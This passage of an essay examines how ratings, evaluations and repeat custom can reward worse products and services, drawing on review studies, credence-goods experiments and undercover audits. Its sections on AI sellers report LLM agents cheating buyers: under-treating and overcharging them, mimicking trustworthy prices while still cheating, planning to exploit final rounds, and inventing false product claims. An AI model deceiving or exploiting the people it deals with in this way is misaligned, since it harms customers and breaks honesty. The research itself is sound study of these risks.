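| Below outdoors, low fan (preregistered) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Below outdoors, high fan (preregistered) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Same, less 13.1°F, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Same, less 13.1°F, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Below the room with the unit off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Another commenter fitted a simple model of heat leaking into the room and also got a factor of nearly two, but found it hard to be confident of anything on this evidence. That caution seems right, because a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature and Wentworth timed his runs around his meetings.

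### Why neither side gave way

Wentworth changed his mind about experiments more than about air conditioners. He wrote that a chosen measure will nearly always miss what it was meant to capture, especially on the first try. His own measure was a proxy of this kind, though he had chosen it with no intention of gaming it. He also noted that he had just discarded an analysis that went against him, and that he should watch for that habit. His main conclusion stood, because a second hose costs about $20 and the air conditioner $300 to $500. He thought the improvement would have to be well under 30% before the second hose stopped being an obvious bargain.

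Christiano raised his estimate of the loss from 25 or 30% to between 35 and 40%, though he didn't think the experiment's results gave him much reason to. Correcting his assumed exhaust temperature from about 130°F to a more realistic 100°F roughly doubled the loss. An energy-efficiency consultant noted that lower pressure indoors also reduces the air escaping through the walls, so only about half the exhaust brings extra hot air in, which halved the loss. Accounting for humidity raised it by about half. These changes brought the calculated estimate to around 40%, and Wentworth endorsed that summary.

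By then they disagreed less about the physics than about how much of the loss buyers fail to see. In the comments on johnswentworth's plan, Christiano put the hidden part at perhaps 10%. He argued that people judge an air conditioner by how cool it makes them and the room, and that they already feel the effect of most of the air that leaks in, because it comes through the window beside the machine. They miss only the extra heat in other rooms, which they care less about. This is a good point, but somebody who has only ever used a one-hose air conditioner knows that the room is at 74°F without knowing that another design could have cooled it to 71°F.

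The engineers in the discussion doubted that a second hose would add only $20 to the cost. A proper two-hose unit needs a second fan, separate internal ducts, a bigger window fitting and perhaps a bigger box, and it is noisier. The one-hose machine had also cooled Wentworth's room to about 66°F, colder than many people want, on a day in the mid-eighties. The efficiency consultant replied that even if the second hose added $30 to a $200 machine, 15% more money would buy at least 25% more cooling, so many buyers would do better with a smaller two-hose unit.

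One participant checked a large Dutch online shop and found that 3 of the 694 air conditioner models with a labelled hose count had two hoses. He took this as strong evidence that the market meets people's needs in a country where an air conditioner may run for only a few days a year. But the result would be just as likely if hardly anybody knew to ask for a second hose. Neither sales nor star ratings can show which explanation is right.

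### Stars and laboratory scores

To find out how common badly designed products are, we need to look at many products that nobody chose for their faults, not one air conditioner picked because it looked badly designed. The best-known attempt, *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016), compared average Amazon ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products. It covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, all ones where buyers broadly agree on what counts as better, which should have favoured the ratings.

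Star ratings and test scores barely agreed. According to CU Boulder's (2016) account of the study, the product with more stars in a pair had a 57% chance of also doing better in the tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If both measures followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2. Ratings also did not predict resale prices. Köcher and Köcher (2018) later replicated the weak link between ratings and test scores in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*.

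Some of the disagreement is noise, which more reviews would reduce. If individual scores typically vary by 1.2 stars, an average of 25 of them will typically be off by about a quarter of a star, enough to put a 4.3-star product above a 4.5-star one. De Langhe and colleagues found that many averages are based on too few ratings, and that shoppers trust those averages just as much as others.

Among products with equal test scores, expensive ones and those from premium brands got higher ratings. Perhaps these products have strengths that the laboratory didn't test, or perhaps people enjoy a product more when they have paid a lot for it and recognize the name. A firm that raises its ratings through its brand alone is a little like the tutoring service with the flattering progress charts, although a buyer who knows what she is paying for may still be happy to pay for the name.

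Worse products can get higher ratings than better ones even when nobody manipulates the ratings. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, report that experienced buyers tend to choose better products, expect more from them and rate them more strictly. A camera that only enthusiasts buy may therefore average 4.3 stars while a worse one, bought mostly by beginners, averages 4.6. A gap between ratings and quality is weak evidence of satisfaction-gaming because inexperienced buyers, small samples and brand loyalty can all produce it.

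### Doctors and teachers

Patients are better able to judge whether a doctor listens, explains things and runs on time than whether she chose the right treatment. In *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (2018), Daskivich, Houman and colleagues compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with their clinical records, including readmissions, length of stay, cost and adherence to guidelines. They found no significant association on any of the sites. Of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance, between 5% and 32% were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the site, when chance alone would give about 25%. A sample of 78 could easily be too small to detect a modest association, and doctors at the same hospital may not differ much in performance.

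Patient ratings seem to track quality better for whole hospitals than for individual doctors. *Associations Between Web-Based Patient Ratings and Objective Measures of Hospital Quality* (Greaves, Pape and colleagues, 2012) found that English hospitals with better online ratings tended to have lower death and readmission rates. Hospitals that patients rated as cleaner also had fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists antibiotics. This may be because a hospital's average draws on more ratings than a single doctor's, and because patients can see whether a hospital is dirty.

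Teaching is closest to the example of the two tutoring assistants. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everybody in a course the same exam and requires them to take follow-on courses, so researchers can compare how much each professor's students still know later. Professors whose students did well in the current course got better evaluations, but better evaluations went with worse results in the later courses. Students seem to have rewarded teaching that helped with the next exam, before they could know how well it had prepared them for later courses.

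A smaller experiment, reported in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), suggests why. Harvard physics students studied the same material either through polished lectures or by struggling with problems in groups. The students who struggled learned more but felt that they had learned less. A tutor who sets hard problems can therefore get lower ratings than one who gives fluent explanations, even when the first tutor's students learn more.

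*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found almost no relationship between student evaluations and learning. It reexamined the studies in Cohen (1981), a review that supporters of evaluations could cite for decades because it reported a correlation of 0.43, and argued that small samples had inflated that figure. The updated result isn't quite as bad as the negative relationship at the Air Force Academy, and the relationship probably varies with the course and with how soon researchers test learning. Most universities that use these evaluations to decide on promotions never test learning.

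### Bought, inflated and generated ratings

The ratings discussed so far were sincere, but sellers can also buy ratings. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) includes a study, written with Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, of how this worked on Amazon. Sellers advertised in private Facebook groups that averaged about 16,000 members. A member bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal, sometimes with a few extra dollars. Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020.

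The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them advertised, slightly more than their competitors, so they weren't obviously bad. Once recruiting began, the average score in new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5, the number of reviews nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from around 16 units to 20. The rise in ratings started to fade after a couple of weeks. To check that the reviews caused the increase in sales, the researchers studied a brief period when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and again found a large effect.

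None of this proves that buyers lost out. Economists have shown that good sellers may gain the most from fake reviews, because they can expect the customers they attract to be pleased, come back and tell their friends. A new product also needs its first reviews. If the products were good, honest reviews should have kept the ratings up after the sellers stopped paying. Instead, the ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, most of all for young products, and He concludes that the products that relied on fake reviews were mostly low-quality. Part of the rise may have occurred because complaints make up a larger share of new reviews when the paid praise stops. But unpaid customers were clearly less happy than the ratings had suggested.

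The reviewers in this market bought the product, so Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. Wentworth relied partly on that label when he argued that fake reviews couldn't explain his air conditioner's 4.7 stars. He may well have been right about that machine, but the label is weaker evidence than it looks.

Ratings can lose their meaning without fraud. On platforms where people hire freelancers, a bad public score can lose a worker future jobs, and most clients don't want to feel responsible for that. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that public ratings on one such platform rose for years, while private feedback that workers couldn't see showed much more dissatisfaction. When the platform began showing future clients a summary of the private scores, those scores started to inflate too. The consequences that make a rating useful to other people also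 make raters reluctant to be frank. A thumbs-down to a chatbot doesn't hurt anyone's livelihood, so this particular pressure may not affect ratings of AI assistants.

Language models have made convincing reviews easy to write. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and language models did as badly or worse. In the same year Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined nearly 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products and classed about 3% as AI-written. These were more likely to be five-star reviews than the rest. The 3% may include honest opinions that customers asked a chatbot to write up, and the detector may have missed other machine-written reviews.

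Cheaper writing matters most where writing is a large share of the cost of a fake review. In the Facebook market, most of the cost was refunding the reviewer for the product, which sold for $33 on average, so saving the reviewer ten minutes of typing saves the seller very little. On a site where anybody can post without buying anything, writing was most of the cost, and that cost is now close to zero.

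### What the tests leave out

De Langhe's study drew three sharp commentaries from other marketing scholars, which de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein answered in *Star Wars* (2016). Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance matters to consumers, only a small minority of whom consult Consumer Reports. Russell Winer and Peter Fader called the results neither insightful nor important. Robert Kozinets thought the study covered very little of what people experience when they buy and use things. De Langhe and colleagues agreed with Kozinets, but replied to Simonson that performance does matter. Their own evidence supports this, since shoppers in the study treated stars as a guide to quality.

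Still, Simonson's question limits what we can conclude from a low correlation. A laboratory can rank air conditioners by how much heat they remove per unit of electricity and check whether their star ratings follow the same order, but it can't determine how much cooling a person should give up for a machine that is $50 cheaper, quieter, or easier to carry upstairs. A rating that takes taste, convenience and price into account ought to differ from a test score that doesn't, and two sensible buyers may rank the same two machines in opposite orders. Test scores also depend on weights chosen by someone at the testing organisation.

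Comparing ratings with independent tests is therefore most useful where people want much the same thing and can't easily tell whether they got it. For example, students in a required calculus course need to be able to do calculus in the next one, and a parent buying a car seat wants it to hold in a crash. For air conditioners, a more telling test would show buyers both machines, with their prices, their noise levels and the temperature in every room, and ask which one they wanted, but nobody in the dispute tried this.

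## Laboratory markets where the seller knows more than the buyer

Feedback is hardest to compare with quality for credence goods, such as a car repair the driver may not have needed, because someone must first find out what the buyer needed. Economists avoid this problem by running laboratory markets for invented goods. The experimenter decides what each buyer needs and records what each seller provides, and so can always tell which sellers cheated which buyers.

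### The game

The standard version comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In its competitive form, four sellers compete for four buyers, and a round goes like this:

1. Each seller posts two prices, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. One is for a minor treatment, which costs the seller 2, and the other is for a major treatment, which costs 6.
2. Each buyer has a big problem with probability 0.5 and a small one otherwise, but she doesn't know which. She looks at the prices and either picks a seller or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6.
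3. The seller diagnoses her problem, always correctly, and then chooses a treatment and a price to charge. The major treatment solves both kinds of problem, and the minor treatment solves only small ones.
4. The buyer gets 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't. She pays either way.

The seller can cheat in three ways. *Under-treatment* means giving the minor treatment for a big problem, so the driver pays and the car still won't start. *Over-treatment* means giving the major treatment for a small problem, as when a mechanic replaces parts that were fine. *Overcharging* means doing the minor treatment and billing for the major one.

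Buyers see only what they gained or lost. They notice under-treatment at once, but a seller who gives everyone the minor treatment looks competent to every buyer whose problem was small. Even so, these buyers are unusually well informed. Unlike parents who pay for a flattering maths tutor, they know the odds, the sellers' costs and whether the treatment worked.

### What theory predicts

Suppose that sellers care only about money and buyers know it. With no rules, a seller's best plan is to give everyone the minor treatment and charge the higher price, *p*. This solves the small problems that half of the buyers have, which gains them 10 each, but none of the big problems, so a purchase is worth 5 − *p* on average. Staying out is worth 1.6 and prices are whole numbers, so buyers enter only if *p* is 3 or less. Competition pushes the price down to 3, the lowest that leaves the seller any profit,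 and buyers earn 2 on average.

Now suppose that buyers can verify which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the price posted for it. The seller will then favour whichever treatment has the larger markup over cost. If the major treatment has the larger markup, everyone gets it, and the lowest profitable price, 7, leaves buyers with 3. If the minor treatment has the larger markup, everyone gets that, and at a price of 3 buyers average 2. But a seller who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat. Buyers then pay 5 on average, always have their problem solved, and average 5, so sellers with equal markups should take all the business. (This assumes that a seller who gains nothing by cheating is honest.)

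Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can charge either price. Sellers always charge the higher one. Buyers expect this, so they compare only that price. Treatment costs 4 on average, so competition brings the price down to 5, and buyers again earn 5 on average.

| Rule | Price charged | Predicted cheating | Buyer's average | Buyer's and seller's gains combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
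| None | 3 | Under-treatment, overcharging | 2 | 3 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 or 7 | None | 5 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | Overcharging | 5 | 6 |

These figures assume that a seller without customers earns nothing. In the 2011 experiment, such a seller also received 1.6, so the exact prediction is that sellers sometimes post higher prices.

Repeated dealing can keep sellers honest when nobody knows when it will end, but these games last a known number of rounds, usually 16. In the last round a seller has no future sales to protect, so he cheats. Buyers expect this however he behaved earlier, so being honest in round 15 gains him nothing in round 16, and he cheats in round 15 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. A reputation that each buyer keeps privately, from her own dealings with a seller, should therefore have no effect on how sellers behave.

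The argument doesn't necessarily hold when buyers can choose among sellers. If every seller charges 3 in the closing rounds, a buyer loses nothing by returning to the one who treated her well, and that seller gains a customer. Dulleck and colleagues show that this small reward can support better treatment, at a price of 5, for the first nine rounds. So in theory, private reputation can help in a competitive market with no rules, but it isn't certain to.

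### What people did

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students and ran every combination of four conditions: whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether buyers could recognize a seller from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among sellers. In the markets without competition, the computer paired each buyer with one seller.

Without competition or any rules, buyers still bought 45% of the time, although trade should have collapsed because no price suited both sides. Sellers under-treated 53% of big problems and overcharged for small problems in 88% of the cases where they could. Just over a quarter of the sellers gave the minor treatment every time, while about as many gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though nothing forced them to.

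These are the results with competition:

| Rule | Can buyers recognize sellers? | Buyers who bought | Big problems under-treated | Small problems overcharged | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73% | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| None | Yes | 85% | 64% | 62% | 0.94 |
| Verifiable treatment | No | 88% | 53% | – | 2.18 |
| Verifiable treatment | Yes | 93% | 36% | – | 2.59 |
| Liability | No | 99% | – | 70% | 4.56 |
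| Liability | Yes | 98% | – | 66% | 4.71 |

Liability made by far the largest difference. It rules out under-treatment, the only kind of cheating that leaves the buyer with nothing, and overcharging under liability did little harm because the two prices were usually close together. Liability is harder to impose outside the laboratory, because a court can't easily tell whether a patient is still in pain, and the outcome often depends on the customer's behaviour as well as the seller's.

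Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought in more buyers, but it didn't reduce cheating overall. In the markets without rules, buyers did worse on average than if they had stayed out of the market.

The effects of reputation should interest anyone who relies on retention. When buyers in the competitive market without rules could recognize sellers, participation rose from 73% to 85%. Cheating fell somewhat, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the average buyer earned 0.94, still well below the 1.6 she would have earned by not trading. Without competition, reputation again increased trade, from 45% to 63%, while under-treatment stayed about the same. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that giving sellers the chance to build a reputation can hurt customers by making them too trusting.

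Buyers punished the cheating they could see. In the markets with neither competition nor liability, 57% bought again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after under-treatment. But a buyer with a small problem learned nothing about her seller's honesty, so buyers were slow to learn which sellers were honest. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found much stronger effects of reputation in a market for an experience good, which is essentially the same game with only big problems, where cheating always comes to light. Adding small problems is enough to weaken the effect of reputation badly.

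The main surprise was that verifiability made almost no difference without competition. The experimenters judged it nearly useless, though buyers in the competitive markets did noticeably better with it. One reason it helped so little is that sellers hardly ever posted equal markups. They preferred prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller but also make the minor treatment more profitable.

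Even equal markups didn't guarantee honesty. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem is left with 6 after the minor treatment and 2 after the major one. A seller who dislikes being worse off than the buyer can therefore equalize their earnings by over-treating her, without losing any money, and many sellers did. Sellers have much less reason to do this under liability, because those who want more of the money can simply overcharge.

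Over-treatment was otherwise rare. It is more common in medicine, where insurers often pay the bill, someone else sets the fees and doctors can't be certain of a diagnosis. Researchers have found all three kinds of cheating in real car repairs.

### When an AI plays the seller

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of the game with people recruited online and AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some markets had only people, some had only AI agents, and some had human buyers facing AI sellers.

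The markets with only AI agents failed completely unless sellers were liable, in which case every buyer bought. In 40 simulated markets per condition, no AI buyer approached an AI seller when there were no rules or when treatment was verifiable. The sellers' prices were too high for a buyer who expected them to cheat, and that expectation was usually right. Claude cheated both when told to maximize its own payoff and when given no objective. Telling it to maximize the two players' total payoff made it honest in these markets, but buyers couldn't see that instruction and still stayed away.

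People did much better with each other. With no rules, 66% of human buyers approached a human seller. Only 15 to 20% of sellers overcharged, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four potential customers. When the sellers were AI agents acting for a person who would keep the earnings, only 44 to 50% of buyers approached them.

That distrust was sensible because Erlei had told these agents to care only about the seller's payoff, and with no rules they under-treated and overcharged everyone. Buyers earned about 1.85 on average in the all-human market but between −0.2 and 0.9 with AI sellers. Sellers' average earnings rose from 0.8 to between 1.3 and 2.5. A seller who looked only at revenue would have had good reason to switch to the AI, even though it attracted fewer customers and reduced the total gains from trade.

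Prices that usually signal honesty can lose that meaning when an AI seller copies them. Erlei put 300 examples from the all-human market in one version's instructions, showing the prices buyers had seen and the choices they had made. When treatment was verifiable, this agent posted prices of 4 and 8, whose equal markups remove a seller's reason to cheat. Participation rose to 67%, the same as with human sellers. But the agent still gave everyone the minor treatment, and buyers ended up slightly worse off than with the version that had seen no examples, which attracted fewer buyers. The agent had copied the prices people trusted without the honest treatment that usually came with them. The study gives no evidence that it planned this, but satisfaction-gaming can happen without a plan.

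### Disclosing the AI's objective

Erlei then let human sellers decide whether to hand their choices to the AI. A large majority did, and more did when they could choose its objective. Of the sellers who chose an objective, about 20% told the AI to optimize only for fairness between buyer and seller. Most of the rest told it to maximize either their own payoff or the total payoff. A small majority picked an objective that took the buyer's payoff into account.

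Some buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen, and others could see only the prices and whether the seller had delegated. When objectives were hidden and there were no rules, 53% of buyers went to a selfish AI and 20% to one that maximized total income. The selfish AI was cheaper, with prices of 3 and 5 compared with 4 and 8, but at a price of 5 a buyer who expects the minor treatment earns zero on average. When objectives were disclosed, the selfish AI's share fell to 11% and the other's rose to 58%. Participation rose from 66% to 80%, total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum, and buyers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9.

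In other markets, every AI seller was selfish, and disclosure only told buyers this. Participation fell from 70% to 56%, and many of the remaining buyers switched to human sellers. Yet buyers' average earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1. Judging the two versions by how many customers they attracted would therefore favor the one without disclosure, where buyers earned less.

So disclosure gives sellers with considerate agents a way to win business, but sellers have reasons to avoid it. With no rules, they earned the most, 1.9 on average, when their agents were selfish and buyers didn't know. They earned 1.5 when they could choose an objective and buyers could see it. The experimenter also guaranteed that every disclosure was true. In an ordinary market, a seller could falsely describe a selfish agent as considerate, so somebody would have to verify the claim. Erlei didn't tell the sellers that buyers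 might see their choice, so it isn't clear what they would have chosen if they had known.

Even a true disclosure can leave out something the buyer cares about. An agent that maximizes the total payoff has no incentive to leave a big problem unsolved, but its objective doesn't depend on who gets the money. In the all-AI markets with liability, the agent with that objective overcharged 92% of the time.

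### Sixteen rounds of cheating and repeat custom

Buyers in Erlei's study play only once and can't return, so it provides little evidence about retention. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play the same game in 600 single-round markets and in 16-round markets, with 15 of the longer markets for each condition. The sellers again had either no objective or one of three: their own payoff, fairness or the total payoff.

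In the single-round markets with no rules, buyers avoided all sellers except those that maximized the total payoff, whose prices were very low. In the longer markets, sellers began to undercut each other, and most buyers were buying by about the fourth round. Buyers came back because prices had fallen, and they paid little attention to whether the markups gave sellers a reason to cheat. The sellers had not become more honest. Those told to maximize their own payoff under-treated essentially every big problem, and those with no stated objective under-treated at least 87%.

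Buyers who returned to a seller were sometimes making a mistake. With no rules, buyers who could recognize selfish sellers paid about 4.1 on average. If half of all problems are big and no seller solves the big ones, a purchase at that price is worth about 0.9, while staying out is worth 1.6. Returning could be reasonable when treatment was verifiable, because prices fell below 3. At 2.9, a purchase is worth 2.1 even from a seller who always cheats. Buyers may therefore return to a bad service because its price is low enough to justify the risk.

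The figures for verifiable treatment and recognizable sellers make the problem with retention especially plain:

| Sellers' objective | Buyers who bought, per round | Average price paid | Big problems under-treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 99.5% | 2.89 | 99% |
| Own payoff | 99.7% | 2.86 | 100% |
| Fairness | 99.8% | 5.78 | 2% |
| Total payoff | 94.3% | 4.24 | 13% |

Nearly all buyers participated, whether sellers solved almost every big problem or almost none. The only market that lost a noticeable share of its buyers was one of the two where sellers were mostly honest. Price distinguished honest sellers from the others much better than participation did, because solving big problems costs more. But a buyer who didn't already know this would be drawn to the low price.

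Reputation had small and mixed effects on cheating. With no rules, being recognizable reduced under-treatment from nearly 100% to 87% among sellers without a stated objective, and didn't change it among selfish sellers. Erlei and Meub also report large effects on buyers' incomes, in opposite directions for the two types of seller. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers facing selfish sellers earned $55 in total when they could recognize them and $160 when they couldn't. With sellers that had no stated objective, buyers earned $184 when they could recognize them and $103 when they couldn't. The four buyers would have earned about $102 in total by staying out of the market in every round.

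Those incomes are probably weaker evidence about reputation than they seem. The selfish sellers charged nearly the same prices in both conditions and never solved a big problem in either, so a purchase succeeded only when the buyer's problem was small. The reported prices, participation and incomes imply that about 48% of purchases succeeded with reputation and 69% without it. Buyers in the anonymous markets seem to have drawn easier problems by chance. The same kind of luck appears to explain some of the opposite gap for sellers with no stated objective. The fraud rates are better evidence than the incomes because they count only buyers with big problems, and so don't depend on this luck.

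The considerate sellers solved nearly all big problems, but with no rules the ones that maximized the total payoff charged so little that they lost money, which would bankrupt a real firm. The considerate sellers' good behaviour also came from a single sentence in their instructions, whereas a commercial agent's priorities may come from its training, its operator's instructions and whatever has earned money before. The experiments show that an objective matters a great deal once it is set, but they don't show which objectives a market would produce.

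### Public ratings and complaints

In all these games, buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Real buyers can also read other people's ratings, and several studies from 2026 gave AI agents similar information. None of those studies repeats the credence goods game with a model newer than GPT-5.1 (November 2025), so it remains unclear whether more capable buyers would detect the cheating or more capable sellers would cheat more skilfully.

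*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where agents running on the older GPT-4o sold experience goods. A seller earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. With public ratings alone, about 46 of the 357 sales in a typical run (13%) were counterfeits of this kind. Cheating was far less common than in the GPT-5.1 markets, as one would expect when buyers can always tell afterwards what they bought and can warn each other. However, the models and payoffs also differed. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, all of them said they intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them.

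The researchers then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if it was false, so a successful challenge turned the cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Counterfeit sales fell to 14 per run, and both sellers' profits and buyers' gains rose. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each condition had only five runs, and counterfeit sales fell below 10 even without deposits in other runs where sellers could message each other. The deposit works much like liability, and both require that somebody can establish what the buyer received.

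Buyers may also ignore a good signal. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers, some of them controlled by a single fraudster, and tested three frontier models as buyers. The fraudulent sellers' reputation scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while the honest sellers' scores stayed nearly perfect, but the buyers didn't use the difference systematically. Still, even when nine of the 12 sellers were fraudulent, those sellers took only 10 to 17% of the revenue, partly because buyers made fewer purchases.

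Claims such as "organic" or "clinically tested" are closer to true credence goods. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the claims they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. AI buyers shown an honest listing and one with invented features chose the latter at least 80% of the time, so dishonest sellers had better sales figures.

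The platform in this simulation can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. Yang and colleagues propose ignoring complaints up to the rate an honest seller would receive and lowering a seller's reputation for any above that. The penalty is harsher for sellers with high reputations, because buyers trust them more and scrutinize them less. Under this rule, dishonest sellers lost business and honest ones kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

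The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They cut their false claims only when a falling score also triggered a note telling them to reconsider their recent changes. The note didn't mention honesty. A general reminder to reflect, sent at the same moments, had almost no effect.

This scheme works without direct evidence of the truth, but only if misled buyers complain clearly more often than satisfied ones. As the two rates converge, a dishonest seller can hide more false claims among the mistaken complaints, until the scheme no longer protects buyers. Yang and colleagues recommend getting a better complaint signal in that case, but a customer who never learns that her shampoo wasn't organic has no reason to complain.

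## Undercover purchases from mechanics, taxis and clinics

Customers can't report cheating they don't notice, so researchers make undercover purchases for which they already know the right service. They choose a need, such as a trip across town or the repair of a laptop fault they created themselves, and establish what would meet it. They then send trained buyers to real businesses with the same request and a fixed script, and compare what each business sold with what the buyer needed. They can also change one line of the script to learn what makes sellers cheat more.

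In medicine, these buyers are called standardized or simulated patients. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, describe them as local people who present the same case to many providers without revealing that it is a test. Ordinary records can't replace them. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that if a doctor misdiagnosed a patient, researchers had nothing to compare her care against. Testing doctors' knowledge didn't help much either, because what doctors knew differed systematically from what they did.

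Like the laboratory markets, this design has a known right answer, but the sellers are real and don't know anyone is watching. Its main weaknesses are that the buyer is usually a stranger on a first visit, and that a bad repair may come from incompetence rather than dishonesty. Researchers therefore prefer faults that any competent seller should recognize.

### Taxi rides in Athens

Taxi rides are especially suitable for undercover purchases, because drivers rarely misunderstand where a passenger wants to go. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which five undercover passengers, working in groups of three, took 348 rides on 16 routes. The first passenger named the destination in Greek, the second added that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same as the second, but in English. Fares are the same all over Greece, so a driver could assume that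 the Greek visitor knew how they worked and the foreigner didn't.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, explains how the team measured cheating. The three passengers left a minute or two apart, so they faced nearly the same traffic, and each carried a hidden GPS logger. The researchers used the recorded routes to identify detours and calculate the correct fare. A driver may have a good reason to take a longer route, but that reason should apply equally to all three passengers.

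Taxi drivers' detours were about twice as long for foreigners and out-of-town Greek speakers as for locals. Drivers also overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of credence goods experiments. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare, while the detours cost less than €1 on average. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners, although they would probably never see the passenger again and kept any extra money themselves. The full study found no effect of perceived income on cheating, although drivers had seemed to cheat well-dressed passengers more in the first 174 rides (*What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, 2013).

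A stranger who takes a taxi to his hotel has no other ride to compare it with. He could look up the tariff, but few people would do that over €3, so a polite driver who cheated him might still get five stars. Locals would rate the same driver highly because he had treated them well. The locals' knowledge didn't protect strangers, because drivers could tell the two groups apart from a single sentence.

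### When somebody else pays

Sellers also respond to signs that the customer won't care about the price. The University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016) describes an experiment by Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter at 61 Austrian computer repair shops, about a quarter of the country's total. The researchers destroyed a memory module in otherwise perfect computers, a fault that should take at most half an hour to fix. Every customer asked for a receipt, but some said they needed it for their insurance.

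The average bill was €70 without insurance and €129 with it. Five shops did useless extra repairs for insured customers, and their bills averaged about €200. But longer billed time accounted for about 70% of the difference in price. On the 27 invoices that listed hours, the average rose from 33 minutes to 61.

The shops repaired 58 of the 61 computers, so nearly all customers got what they had asked for. Customers couldn't see how long the technician had worked, and an invoice for one hour looks normal. Those with insurance had little reason to ask about the hours. An insurer comparing many invoices for the same fault would have a better chance of noticing overbilling than any one customer.

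Higher spending on insured customers could mean that sellers offer better service when money is less of a concern. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment by Fangwen Lu (2014) that tested this explanation in Chinese hospitals. Doctors who expected a share of the patient's drug spending wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who would get no share treated the two groups alike, so concern for the patient is an unlikely explanation. A further 400 taxi rides in Athens gave a similar result. Passengers who said their employer would reimburse them were about 17% more likely to be overcharged, but drivers didn't take them on longer detours than other passengers.

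### Garages and the promise of repeat business

If the prospect of repeat business disciplines sellers, a garage should treat a likely regular better than someone it will never see again. Henry Schneider (2012) tested this by making 91 garage visits in a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light. On some visits he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. On others he said he was moving away and left packing boxes visible in the back of the car.

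Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits and missed at least one of the planted faults on about 80%. The prospect of repeat business did not significantly change the repairs they recommended or the prices they quoted for them, but it reduced the diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70. Customers can judge that fee on the spot more easily than any other part of the service, so a garage that wants them to return has good reason to keep it low.

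Some of these mechanics were probably careless rather than dishonest, since a garage earns nothing by overlooking a faulty tail-light. The customer could find that fault by walking around the car, but if the engine overheats a month later, she may not connect it with the inspection. She may even recommend a mechanic who replaced a part that was fine.

Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel (2015) analyzed the German Automobile Association's test visits to 134 German garages. The results offer some evidence that repeat business matters. Only 4.5% of the garages billed for a repair they hadn't done, but this was more common within 1.5 kilometres of a motorway exit, where more customers are passing through, and at garages in financial trouble. It was less common where there were more competitors nearby. Rasch and Waibel compared existing garages, which may differ in other ways, whereas Schneider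 varied what each garage believed about the customer.

### A healthy tooth and three illnesses

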